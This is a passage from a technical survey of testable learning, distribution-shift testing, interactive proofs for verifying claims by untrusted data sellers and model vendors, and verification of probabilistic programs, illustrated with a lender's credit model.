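Total variation distance takes every event into account, including whether the applicant is on a particular list of a trillion points. Few learning algorithms depend on such events, but many depend on the distribution in some way. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives a small example. There are N points, and all but √N of them have the same label. If the points are uniformly distributed, a learner can look at one labelled point and predict that label everywhere. For N = 10,000, its expected error is about 2%. But if the distribution concentrates on the 100 exceptional points and the learner draws an ordinary one, it will be wrong most of the time. Ruling this out from unlabelled data takes on the order of √N samples, or about 100 here, even though one labelled point is enough to predict well when the distribution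 is uniform.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan turned this concern into a general definition in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). Their main example is the halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off, as a simple credit score does to approve applicants. They consider agnostic learning, in which some labels may be wrong and the learner's error must be within ε of the best halfspace's error. If the d features follow a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), a known algorithm does this in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Without a distributional assumption, every known algorithm takes time exponential in d.

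Rubinfeld and Vasilyan attach a tester to the learner and place two requirements on the pair:

- *Composability.* On any source that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner must, with high probability, come within ε of the best error in its class.
- *Completeness.* If the examples really follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

Composability is this model's version of soundness. It lets the tester accept a source that is far from Gaussian, as long as the learner still works on it.

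When the tester accepts, we learn that no other halfspace would do much better than the learner's. We can't learn this by measuring the learner's error on fresh labelled data. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the measured error is 25%. If some halfspace has almost no error and the learner missed it because the data were not Gaussian, the tester must reject. If the data are Gaussian and every halfspace is wrong at least 24% of the time, the tester must accept. The measured error is the same in both cases. It is enough for a statistical certificate if a lender only wants to know how often the model is wrong.

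The tester for halfspaces works by moment matching. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂², and its degree is the number of factors. For a standard bell curve, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal chance matches the first three, but its fourth moment is 1, so a test of degree four would reject it. The steps are:

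1. For each feature, check that values beyond a large cut-off are rare. If they are common, reject.
2. Draw fresh samples and discard those with a feature beyond the cut-off.
3. Compute every moment up to degree Δ and compare it with the Gaussian value. If any of them differs by more than a tiny tolerance, reject.
4. Otherwise accept.

Matching moments guarantee that the points neither spread too widely nor crowd into a narrow band in any direction. On any such distribution, each halfspace has a polynomial of fairly low degree that approximates it, and the learner can find a good polynomial by regression.

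The pair runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), which other researchers soon improved to d^Õ(1/ε²). For a fixed ε, this is polynomial in the number of features, whereas testing the distribution itself takes exponential or infinite resources. But the exponents are enormous. The original tester sets Δ to ln⁴(1/ε)/ε⁴, which is about 281,000 for ε = 0.1. Even at degree four, 100 features have about 4.6 million moments. The result describes how the running time grows and is not a practical procedure for a lender.

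### When the new data have no labels

Fresh labels are often unavailable when they matter most. This year's applicants have not yet repaid or defaulted, so the lender cannot measure errors on them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study this situation. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution D and unlabelled examples from a new distribution D′, about which it assumes nothing. It either rejects or outputs a classifier. In the simplest setting, where one function in the class labels both distributions perfectly, the requirements are:

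- *Soundness.* Except with probability δ, a classifier that the learner outputs is wrong on at most a fraction ε of D′.
- *Completeness.* If D′ equals D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The general algorithm again uses moments. It requires a distribution D with known moments, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on d yes-or-no features, and a degree k that depends on the class of functions.

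1. Estimate the moments of the new data, up to degree 2k.
2. If any of them is not close to the corresponding moment of D, reject.
3. Otherwise fit the best polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, by least squares.
4. Accept, and classify each new input by the sign of p.

Matching moments works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. For example, with one feature x, the squared difference between the lines p(x) = 0.9x and q(x) = x + 0.1 is 0.01x² + 0.02x + 0.01. If x has mean 0 and x² has mean 1, this expression averages 0.02, whatever else is true of the distribution. The two lines therefore have the same average squared difference on the old and new data whenever the first two moments match.

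The true labelling function f is usually not a polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues require two polynomials that bound it, p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, with a small average squared gap under D. These bounds hold at every input, including those drawn from D′. The gap p_up − p_down and the difference p − p_down are both polynomials, so their average squares stay small on D′ if the moments match. Since f lies between p_down and p_up, p must also be close to f on D′.

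The lender's cut-off illustrates a faster method for halfspaces. Suppose the training data show that the true cut-off lies between 59,800 and 60,200. The label of anyone outside that range is certain, so the learner only has to check that few new applicants fall inside it. The check works whether or not incomes otherwise follow D. The method fails for halfspaces so lopsided that every training example has the same label, because the learner can then infer little about where the boundary is. Klivans and colleagues use moments to handle those halfspaces.

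The table lists some of their run times. "Imperfect labels" means that no function in the class needs to fit the data exactly.

| Functions | Training distribution | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin, imperfect labels | any of a broad family that includes the Gaussian | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, perfect labels | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, imperfect labels | Gaussian or uniform | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
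| Decision trees of size s, imperfect labels | uniform | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone functions | uniform | at least 2^Ω(d) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | at least 2^Ω(d) |

A monotone function never changes from yes to no when a feature increases, and a convex set is a region without dents or holes. For both classes, ordinary learners that assume the distribution without checking it take time of roughly 2^√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Requiring them to detect violations of this assumption raises the time to 2^Ω(d), and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved the same bound without distribution shift. Their proof for convex sets uses a long list of Gaussian points, like the one above. After a few are removed, no remaining point lies inside the shape spanned by the others, so a convex set can include any selection of them and leave out the rest. The tester cannot distinguish the list from a Gaussian,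 and the learner cannot predict the label of a point it has not yet seen.

With imperfect labels, the guarantee weakens to an error of O(λ) + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of the errors on D and D′ that any single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's may default twice as often. Every moment of the features would match, so the learner would accept, but λ would be large and the classifier could be badly wrong. Computing λ requires labels from D′, which the lender doesn't have.

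Completeness is also limited, since it requires acceptance only when D′ equals D. A learner that rejected every real shift, however harmless, would satisfy the definition. Some of the algorithms do better. For example, the one for halfspaces through the origin can be set to accept every D′ in the same broad family.

### Testing against a limited set of questions

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes the idea behind the moment tests without using polynomials. For a class F of yes-or-no functions, it defines the fooling distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability of "yes" that any function in F can produce. If F contains every function, this is the total variation distance. A smaller F gives a weaker test that needs fewer resources.

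In one example, the samples are the medical features of patients with a disease, and these features are uniformly distributed in the general population. The test accepts if the patients' features are also uniformly distributed, and must reject if some small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among the patients by more than ε.

The number of samples is at most proportional to v/ε², where v is the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how rich a class of functions is. For halfspaces in d dimensions, v is d + 1, so the test needs on the order of d/ε² samples. By contrast, no finite number of samples is enough to test for a Gaussian in total variation distance. Even when the test needs few samples, the computation may take a very long time, because it has to search F for the function with the largest difference.

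Demographic parity depends only on whether M approves applicants, not on whether its decisions were right, so the lender needs no labels, and F needs just one function for each group, M itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 applicants from a group are enough to estimate its approval rate to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, however many attributes the application form has.

Bun and colleagues also show that a testable learner can serve as such a test. The test runs the learner on an equal mixture of new samples, labelled 1, and reference samples, labelled 0, to distinguish the two. The fooling distance is 0.2 if the best function in F mislabels 40% of the mixture, and zero if it mislabels half. They prove a partial converse for learners that can request the label of any input, and they derive protocols in which an untrusted party who knows D helps with the check.

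*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to properties of a given function, which is closer to verifying a finished M. The tester can run the function on inputs of its choice and also receives samples from D. It accepts if the function has the property and rejects if the function differs from every function with the property on more than a fraction ε of D. Many efficient testers of this kind are correct only under an assumption about D, such as that it is uniform. The paper adds a third answer, "abstain", which the tester may give when D violates the assumption but not when the assumption holds. The probability of a wrong answer must be low whether or not the assumption holds.

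For some properties, this protection requires almost no extra queries or samples. One example is a rule that approves an applicant if every condition on some list holds. Testing whether a function has this form takes about 1/ε queries and samples when D is uniform. A tester that may abstain needs the same number, while one that must give a definite answer for every D needs at least about d^(1/3).

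The result for monotonicity is much worse. This property extends the lender's requirement that "M never refuses the richer of two otherwise identical applicants" to all features. Testers that choose all their queries in advance need about √d queries if D is known to be uniform, but at least about 2^(d^(1/4)) if D may not be uniform and they can abstain when it isn't. So even recognising that the uniformity assumption has failed can take exponentially more queries than testing under it.

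### How far this is from deep networks

Halfspaces, small decision trees and lists of conditions are far simpler than deep networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering deep networks, by extending testable learning with distribution shift to networks that output real numbers. The result needs no assumptions about the new inputs, but it does require bounded labels and a training distribution in which extreme inputs are rare.

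For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids, bounded weights and bounded training inputs, the run time is polynomial in both the number of features and 1/ε. Depth is much more expensive. For general networks whose activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the run time contains the factor

2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε),

where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is already 40,000 before any hidden factors. Each further layer doubles it, and image classifiers often have 50 layers or more.

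The algorithm also fits its own predictor, using a form of polynomial regression, rather than certifying an already trained network. It guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well on the new data as the best network in the class, up to the same kind of unmeasurable λ. A lender with a finished neural network M would have to replace it with that predictor to get the guarantee.

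## Checking claims about data made by an untrusted party

The tests so far use only samples, but another party often knows far more about D than the lender does. A data broker may have millions of applicants' records for sale, or a vendor may have trained a credit model on data it will not release. Both have a motive to exaggerate, so the lender needs a way to use what they know without trusting them.

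In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim by exchanging messages with the untrusted prover who made it. Computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements about an input that both parties can read in full. Chiesa and Gur (2018), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, extended them to claims about probability distributions, which the verifier can only sample.

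The *verifier*, here the buyer, draws independent samples from D. The *prover*, here the seller, knows D completely, has unlimited computing power and may lie. They exchange messages about a claim, and the verifier then accepts or rejects it. The protocol must meet two requirements:

- *Completeness.* If the claim is true, some prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
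- *Soundness.* If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

As in ordinary testing, the verifier may give either answer when a claim falls in the gap between "true" and "false". The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, since repeating the conversation brings both error probabilities close to zero. The main measure of efficiency is the verifier's sample complexity, the number of samples the buyer must draw itself.

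### Why uniformity stays expensive to prove

Chiesa and Gur found that a verifier checking the most basic claim, that the distribution D is uniform over N types, needs on the order of √N samples with or without a prover's help.

Suppose a protocol let the buyer verify that D is uniform using only ten samples. Only one distribution satisfies this claim, and the buyer can write it down. The buyer can therefore work out how an honest seller would answer any message, and play both parts. If D is uniform, the buyer accepts, by completeness. If D is far from uniform, the buyer usually rejects, because soundness holds against every seller strategy, including the simulated one. The buyer would then have an ordinary uniformity test that uses ten samples, and no such test exists for large N. The seller's computing power makes no difference, because the bound is only on the number of samples. Adding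 more sellers doesn't help either.

The argument fails if many distributions make the claim true, because the buyer then doesn't know which of them an honest seller would describe. Herman and Rothblum used this in 2022 to verify properties that don't depend on the names of the types, such as the number of types that occur, the entropy, or the distance from uniform. Estimating these without a prover takes nearly N samples, where N is the number of types. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), the verifier needs only about √N samples if it and the prover each send one message. For a million types, that reduces the 72,000 samples of the tolerant test to about 1,000, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

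*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends the √N sample bound to almost any property, with about √N communication as well, but its protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Another way to reduce the number of samples is to let the verifier request them from a chosen set of types, such as applicants under 30 from one region. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) show in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* that the number of samples then grows only as a power of log N.

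Chiesa and Gur showed that a written proof from the prover can reduce the number of samples the verifier needs at most quadratically, so a test that needs a million samples without a proof would still need at least about a thousand with one. Exchanging messages with the prover can give an exponentially larger reduction, but only if the verifier keeps its random choices secret.

### Proving that data are not uniform

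Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, reverse the claim. A buyer would hardly pay for uniform noise, which it can generate for nothing. A seller is more likely to want to prove that its data are far from uniform, and for that claim a constant number of samples is enough, however large N is. One round of the protocol works like this:

1. The buyer secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads it draws a record from D, and on tails it picks one of the N types uniformly at random.
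2. It sends the result to the seller without revealing where it came from.
3. The seller guesses the source. An honest seller answers "data" if the type has probability at least 1/N under D, and "uniform" otherwise.
4. The buyer accepts if the guess is right.

Let S be the set of types for which the honest seller answers "data", and U the uniform distribution. The seller is right with probability

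½·D(S) + ½·(1 − U(S)) = ½·(1 + D(S) − U(S)).

The difference D(S) − U(S) is the total variation distance between D and U, so no other strategy can do better. If D is at distance ε from uniform, an honest seller guesses the coin correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2. If D is uniform, the message contains no information about the coin, and even a seller with unlimited computing power is right only half the time.

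The source from the previous section never produces half of the types and is uniform over the rest. When the buyer picks a type uniformly, it picks a missing one half the time, and the seller recognises it. When the buyer draws from the data, the seller is always right. Overall, the seller is right 75% of the time.

The buyer can run 50 rounds and accept if at least 32 guesses are right. The honest seller then fails about 3% of the time, and a seller of uniform noise passes about 3% of the time. The test uses at most 50 samples from D, whether there are 10,000 types or a trillion. The collision test needed 1,000 samples for the same source with 10,000 types.

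Tolerance, which was so demanding without a prover, takes few rounds here. Suppose the buyer wants to reject any data within 0.1 of uniform. The best cheating strategy then succeeds in 55% of rounds, and 70 rounds are enough to distinguish 55% from 75% with less than a 5% chance of error in either direction. Small distances are still harder to prove, because the number of rounds grows as 1/ε². At a distance of 0.1, proving that data are not exactly uniform takes about 1,100 rounds.

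### Why the direction of the claim matters

Without a prover, testing uniformity and testing non-uniformity are the same task, because swapping "accept" and "reject" turns one test into the other. With a prover, the tasks differ, because the prover can only help the verifier accept true claims. An honest prover can support a claim of non-uniformity by telling the verifier which types are too common, but has nothing to add to a claim of uniformity.

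Any reference distribution the buyer can sample from, including the lender's written D, can take the place of the uniform distribution. Someone who knows this year's applicants can therefore convince the lender with few samples that its specification is wrong, but convincing it that the specification is still right can take on the order of √N samples. A proof of D, M ⊨ P relies on the specification still being right.

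The buyer can also check several other negative claims with few samples. If the seller claims that income and repayment are related, the buyer sends either the income and repayment from one record or the income from one record and the repayment from another, and the seller has to tell which it is. Canonne and colleagues also treat two sellers who want to prove that their datasets differ, which matters to a buyer who wants the datasets to complement each other. The buyer sends both sellers a record from one of the two datasets, and each reports roughly how common that record is in its own data. The buyer guesses that the record came from the seller who reported the higher figure, and accepts if this is correct. This again takes a constant number of samples, whereas the buyer would need on the order of N^(2/3) without the sellers' help.

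A negative claim, such as that the data is far from uniform, may not be worth much to a buyer, though. Suppose a seller fills a file with a million records of pure noise, each with 100 yes-or-no attributes, and the buyer's samples come from that file. The file contains almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible types, so its distribution is at a distance of almost 1 from uniform, and the seller can pass the test honestly even though the data is worthless.

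The buyer also needs genuine samples from D, and Canonne and colleagues suggest that the seller could commit to its dataset in advance and release a few trusted samples from it. This is realistic for a few dozen records but less so for √N. The seller must not learn which records the buyer received, or it could recognise them when they come back. The protocol also assumes that the seller knows D exactly. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum independently designed protocols in which the prover, like the verifier, has only samples. The prover needs fewer samples if the verifier draws more.

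### Keeping the seller's data secret

If a seller reveals too much about a dataset while proving a claim about it, the buyer no longer needs to buy it. Canonne and colleagues note that earlier protocols let the buyer learn the dataset's whole frequency profile, meaning how many types occur with each frequency. They define a *zero-knowledge* version, in which the buyer could have produced an almost identical record of the conversation without the seller's help, using about the same number of samples.

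Repeating the basic protocol doesn't meet this definition. A buyer who knows only that ε is at least 0.5 would learn from the seller's success rate whether it is 0.5 or 0.9. The protocol can be fixed by making an honest seller almost always right. Suppose the buyer sends ten records at a time, all from D or all from the uniform distribution. For the source with half of its types missing, the seller is wrong only if the buyer chose the uniform distribution and all ten picks avoided the missing types, which happens in about one round in 2,000. The seller's answer now almost always matches the buyer's own coin toss, so the buyer can predict it without asking.

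Sending records in batches also makes nearly uniform data easier to recognise, which would help a cheating seller. Canonne and colleagues therefore use a standard construction called polarization, which moves large distances from uniform towards 1 and small ones towards 0. It requires the smaller distance to be less than the square of the larger one, so a buyer who must accept data at distance 0.5 can reject only data at a distance below 0.25.

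The secrecy guarantee covers only buyers who follow the protocol. A dishonest buyer could send types of its own choosing and learn, one at a time, which are common in the data. Canonne and colleagues leave preventing this as an open problem.

### From data to models

A vendor's claim about a model raises a similar problem. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff defined *PAC verification* ("probably approximately correct") for it in 2021. The prover proposes a model, and the verifier should accept it only if its error is within ε of the lowest error achieved by any model in a given class. As with testable learning, the verifier can't check this by measuring only the proposed model's error.

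One technique is to hide questions with known answers among questions with unknown ones. Suppose a vendor knows which past applicants repaid their loans. A lender working alone would need about 18,400 applicants with known outcomes to estimate a model's error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Instead, it sends the vendor 18,400 applicants whose outcomes it doesn't know, mixed with 300 whose outcomes it does, and asks for every outcome. If the vendor falsifies more than 1% of its answers, the chance that none of the false answers falls on a known case is below 5%. The lender gets an estimate within about 0.02, with at least 90% confidence, from only 300 outcomes of its own.

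Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) state in *Refereed Learning* that an error bound of η generally requires about 1/η² unlabelled samples and 1/η hidden labelled ones. They consider even this too much when finding each label takes a physical experiment, as it does for a model that predicts how proteins interact.

Interaction requires the vendor to be online for every check, and the vendor may have to repeat part of a large computation each time. If the vendor agrees to only one check, all other users have to trust the verifier who carried it out, whose data may not resemble theirs.

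### Certificates that any user can check

In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) have the learner publish a model h together with a certificate. Any user can later check both against a sample from their own distribution, without interacting with the learner.

The method applies to algorithms that learn through *statistical queries*. A query is a yes-or-no question about a single example, such as "does this applicant earn more than 60,000 and repay?" The answer is the probability of "yes" under D, to within a tolerance τ. Many learning algorithms fit this form, including gradient descent, which repeatedly uses queries to estimate the average direction in which to adjust the model. Its queries are *adaptive*, because each depends on earlier answers.

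Adaptive queries require more data because a learner can overfit to the sample used to answer them. Suppose a lender has 100 past applicants with 1,000 recorded attributes, and all the attributes and repayments are independent fair coin tosses. The learner uses its first 1,000 queries to find how often each attribute agrees with repayment. By chance, some agree more than half the time and others less. The learner reverses those that agree less than half the time, then predicts repayment by a majority vote of all 1,000 attributes. It uses its last query to measure how often this vote is correct. The answer is about 99% on the same 100 applicants, but it would be 50% on new applicants.

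Once the learner has published its queries, they form a fixed list, and 100 fresh applicants would be enough to show that the last answer is wrong. For k adaptive queries, the learner needs about √k/τ² samples, and this dependence on k is essentially the best possible. The user needs only about log(k)/τ² samples because the list is fixed. The table leaves out constants, the learner's logarithmic factors and the common factor 1/τ².

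| Adaptive queries (k) | Learner (√k) | User (log k) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate works as follows:

1. The learner runs the algorithm on its own data and records the answer to every query, accurate to within τ/3. It publishes these answers together with h.
2. The user runs the same algorithm, but feeds it the published answers. This reproduces the queries. If the run doesn't end with h, the user rejects.
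3. The user estimates the answers to all k queries from its own sample, also to within τ/3, and rejects if any published answer differs from its estimate by more than 2τ/3.

If the user accepts, every published answer is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the truth for the user's distribution. The algorithm works with any answers that accurate, so h is a valid result for the user, even if the learner cheated or used data from another country. For τ = 0.03 and 10,000 queries, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 64,500 samples for 95% confidence. A million queries would raise this only to about 87,500. The certificate for 10,000 queries takes up 10 kilobytes, at one byte per answer.

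The user doesn't have to check whether the two populations are close in total variation distance. The populations only have to agree on the k queries, much as the fooling distance compares distributions only on a limited set of questions. However, the learner can guarantee acceptance only if the two distributions are equal, so a lender that rejects a certificate can't tell whether the vendor lied or has different customers.

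The meaning of "valid" depends on what someone has proved about the algorithm. If the algorithm provably always finds a nearly optimal model, h is nearly optimal for the user. Gradient descent on a deep network usually has no such proof, so the certificate would show only that the published run could also have happened on the user's distribution.

### Random choices and computing time

Training usually involves random choices, and a dishonest learner could try many of them and publish the run with the best results. Ngo and Kim prevent this by computing the random numbers from a hash of the preceding messages, using the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a standard cryptographic technique. Soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power, in an idealised model that treats the hash as a truly random function.

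The protection weakens quickly with the number of *epochs*, which here means stages that each begin with fresh randomness. For ℓ epochs and a cheater who can evaluate the hash t times, the bound on the probability of a false acceptance grows by a factor of

(t + ℓ)! / (t! · ℓ!).

An algorithm that chooses a random starting point and then proceeds deterministically has one epoch. A cheater who can evaluate the hash a billion times raises the bound by a factor of about a billion, which a protocol can tolerate if its original error is small enough. With ten epochs, the factor is about 3 × 10⁸³. Ordinary stochastic training makes new random choices at every step, so it has far too many epochs for this result.

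The certificates save data but very little computation, because the user has to rerun the whole algorithm and evaluate every query on its own sample. Ngo and Kim prove that, for rich classes of models, a large family of statistical-query protocols cannot avoid this obstacle, even if the parties may interact. If the class has VC dimension d, and τ is about as small as the permitted error ε, the verifier needs at least 2^Ω(√d) queries for PAC verification, and 2^√d is already about 10³⁰ when d = 10,000.

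The bound follows from the efficiency of the method itself. A verifier that makes q queries can check them with about log(q)/τ² samples. Mutreja and Shafer had proved that PAC verification needs a number of samples that grows with √d. A protocol with few queries would need fewer samples than that, so it can't exist. A certificate can therefore be practical for an algorithm that makes few queries, but no protocol in this family can efficiently certify that a model is nearly the best in a rich class for every distribution.

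### Protecting the verifier's sample

A lender checking a vendor's claim may have to use its customers' records, and the protocol of Canonne and colleagues would send such records to the vendor. Du and colleagues study what the verifier, here the lender, can still check if it must protect each record with differential privacy. Information can leak through both the verifier's messages and its final decision.

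In a *public-coin* protocol, the verifier sends only random bits that don't depend on its sample, so only its decision can reveal anything about the sample. A general conversion then makes the protocol private and increases the number of samples by at most a factor of about 1/ε, where ε is now the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stricter privacy. But the original protocol can need more samples if its coins are public. For properties that ignore names, the best known public-coin protocol needs about N^(2/3) samples, compared with √N when the verifier keeps its coins secret. For a million types, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

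Secret coins lose this advantage under strict privacy, when ε is at most about 1/√s for s samples. In this range, Du and colleagues convert any private protocol with one message in each direction into a public-coin protocol that needs essentially the same resources. This works because a very private message hardly depends on the particular sample, so a prover who knows D could predict it. Secret coins help again once ε is at least about log s, which is very weak privacy. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's claims about private protocols with computational soundness, because of an error.

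Privacy requires far fewer extra samples for the published certificates. Ngo and Kim add a term of log(k)/(τε) to the user's log(k)/τ² samples. Ignoring constants, this is 3% more samples when τ = 0.03 and ε = 1.

### Two competing provers

If two vendors offer rival models, the lender can use each vendor to check the other. Canetti and colleagues introduced *refereed learning*, in which a verifier chooses the better of two models by interacting with two provers. The verifier assumes that at least one prover is honest.

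In the simplest protocol, the lender sends both vendors a list of random applicants. Each vendor reports what the two models predict for each applicant and whether the applicant repaid. If the reports differ anywhere, the lender has to investigate only one disputed item, however long the list is. The result shows which vendor lied, and the lender uses the other vendor's answers for everything else.

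Random applicants are of little use if the two models almost always agree. The lender then has to sample from the rare cases where they differ, and a dishonest vendor could give it a biased selection. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol for checking large sums, such as the number of attribute combinations on which the models disagree:

1. One prover states the total, and the subtotals for two halves of the domain.
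2. The other prover points to a half whose subtotal is false, if there is one.
3. The first prover splits that half in two, and the process repeats until a single point remains.
4. The verifier checks that point itself.

With 30 yes-or-no attributes, this narrows a billion combinations down to one in 30 rounds. A false total requires a false subtotal at every step, so the value at the last point is also false, and the verifier detects it. The provers then switch roles. With this tool, the verifier can draw correctly distributed samples from the disagreements. For right-or-wrong predictions, it chooses, with high probability, a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times the better model's error.

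With d yes-or-no attributes, the provers may need on the order of 2^d queries to the models. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, some exponential work is unavoidable in general, even if everyone can read the models' code. Their paper also describes an efficient special case in which each model depends on only a few known attributes. The guarantee does not apply if both provers lie and agree on the same false answers.

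Canetti and colleagues, Canonne and colleagues, Ngo and Kim, and Du and colleagues all offer theory but no software. Some related methods have been implemented. A company uses an older refereed protocol commercially to check computations by competing servers, but that protocol requires a fully specified, deterministic computation whose input the verifier can read. Ngo and Kim mention an implementation of differentially private training that anyone can verify, but it checks whether the training followed the private algorithm, not whether the resulting model is valid for a user's own population.

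## Proving expected values and probabilities for probabilistic programs

When D is written as a program, like a Scenic program or FairSquare's population models, a tool can derive a guaranteed bound by analysing the program's text, without estimating D from samples or asking a prover about it. The same methods work for any program that makes random choices, including randomised algorithms and network protocols that cope with lost messages. A proof can cover every input, whereas running such a program many times gives a statistical certificate only for the inputs tried. The main difficulty is loops, because a program that repeats a step until some random event occurs has infinitely many possible runs.

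### From assertions to expected values

In classical verification, an assertion is true or false in each program state, where a state consists of the values of all variables. Edsger Dijkstra's method of weakest preconditions works backwards from an assertion that should hold at the end and computes the least demanding condition at the start that guarantees it. If x > 5 should hold after the assignment x := x + 1, we replace x by x + 1 and get x + 1 > 5, so x must start above 4.

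For programs with random choices, an assertion is not true or false in each state but a function f that gives the state a non-negative number, possibly infinity. For each starting state, the *weakest pre-expectation* wp[C](f) is the expected value of f when program C ends, with runs that never end contributing zero. If f is the value of a variable, the result is that variable's average final value. If f is 1 where some event holds and 0 elsewhere, the result is the probability that C ends with the event holding.

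Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, give the rules for a small programming language. These are the main ones:

| Program | Its weakest pre-expectation for f |
|---|---|
| x := E | f, with E in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](f)) |
| if φ then C₁ else C₂ | wp[C₁](f) where φ holds, wp[C₂](f) elsewhere |
| C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · wp[C₁](f) + (1 − p) · wp[C₂](f) |
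| while φ do B | the smallest Y that equals wp[B](Y) where φ holds and f elsewhere |

The lender whose staff overturn one in ten refusals of advantaged applicants can serve as an example. For these applicants, the decision is the program

```
if (income > 53000) { approved := 1 }
else { { approved := 1 } [1/10] { approved := 0 } }
```

where the number in square brackets is the probability of the first option. Let f be the variable `approved`. The first branch gives 1, and the second gives 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. The weakest pre-expectation is therefore 1 for incomes above 53,000 and 0.1 for all others.

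We include D by starting the program with a line that draws the income uniformly between 20,000 and 120,000. By the rule for sequences, this line averages the result over all incomes, which gives 0.67 · 1 + 0.33 · 0.1 = 0.703. This is the same 70.3% approval rate as before, but it now follows mechanically from a single program that contains both D and M.

### A bound for a loop

Suppose a program flips a fair coin until it lands tails, adding 1 to c after each heads. The rule for loops gives an equation for the expected final value of c but no method for solving it. Classical verification handles loops with invariants, assertions that every pass through the loop preserves. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan introduced number-valued invariants for probabilistic loops.

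To bound the expected value of f from above, we need a function I with two properties. Where the loop has stopped, I must be at least f. Where it is still running, the average of I after one more pass must be no higher than I is now. For the coin loop, let I be c + 1 while the loop is running and c when it has stopped. With probability one half the flip succeeds, c grows by 1 and the loop continues, so the new value of I is c + 2. Otherwise the loop stops and the value is c. The average is

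0.5(c + 2) + 0.5c = c + 1,

which equals I before the flip. The expected final value is therefore at most the initial c plus 1, for every initial c.

The rule can be proved by induction on n, where the loop is cut off after n passes and unfinished runs score zero. With no passes, every run that would enter the loop scores zero, which is at most I. If the expected score with n passes is at most I in every state, then the expected score with n + 1 passes is at most the average of I after one pass, which is also at most I. So I bounds the expected score for every n, and therefore also bounds the true expected value, which these scores rise towards as n grows. Starting from c = 0, the runs that stop within two, three, four and five flips contribute 0.25, 0.5, 0.69 and 0.81 to the expected value. These contributions approach 1, so the bound is exact in this case.

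A correct bound can fail as an invariant. For the coin loop, the function that equals c + 1 in all states, running or stopped, is a correct upper bound. But if the loop is running, the function's average after one pass is 0.5(c + 2) + 0.5(c + 1) = c + 1.5, which exceeds c + 1 because the function overstates the value of runs that have stopped.

A stronger rule called k-induction can fix this. In each state, it takes the lower of the candidate and the candidate's average after one pass, and then it tries another pass. Here the lower of the two is c + 1 while running and c when stopped, which is the invariant that worked. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with the same coin loop, but treats each success as a cost. It also notes that for some loops and true bounds, no number of extra passes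 is enough.

### Why lower bounds need more

To prove that its demographic parity ratio is at least 0.8, the lender needs an upper bound on the approval rate of advantaged applicants and a lower bound on that of disadvantaged ones. For a program without loops, the rules give the exact value, which serves as both bounds. For loops, mirroring the upper-bound rule by requiring that the average of I never falls can prove false lower bounds. For example, a constant I of 1 never falls, so the mirrored rule would prove that a loop that runs forever finishes with probability at least 1.

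It can fail even for a loop that is certain to stop. For the coin loop, take c + 1 + 2^c while running and c when stopped. One pass gives

0.5(c + 2 + 2^(c+1)) + 0.5c = c + 1 + 2^c,

so the average stays the same, exactly as the rule requires. Starting from c = 0, the rule would prove that the expected final value is at least 2, although it is 1. The extra term behaves like the stake of a gambler who doubles it after every win. After n successes it has grown by a factor of 2^n, but the chance of getting that far is 1/2^n, so its average never shrinks. No run that stops ever collects it.

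The equation for a loop can have many solutions, and the true expected value is the smallest. An invariant I that satisfies the upper-bound rule is at least the smallest solution. Reversing the inequality in that rule shows only that I is at most the largest solution, which may exceed the expected value.

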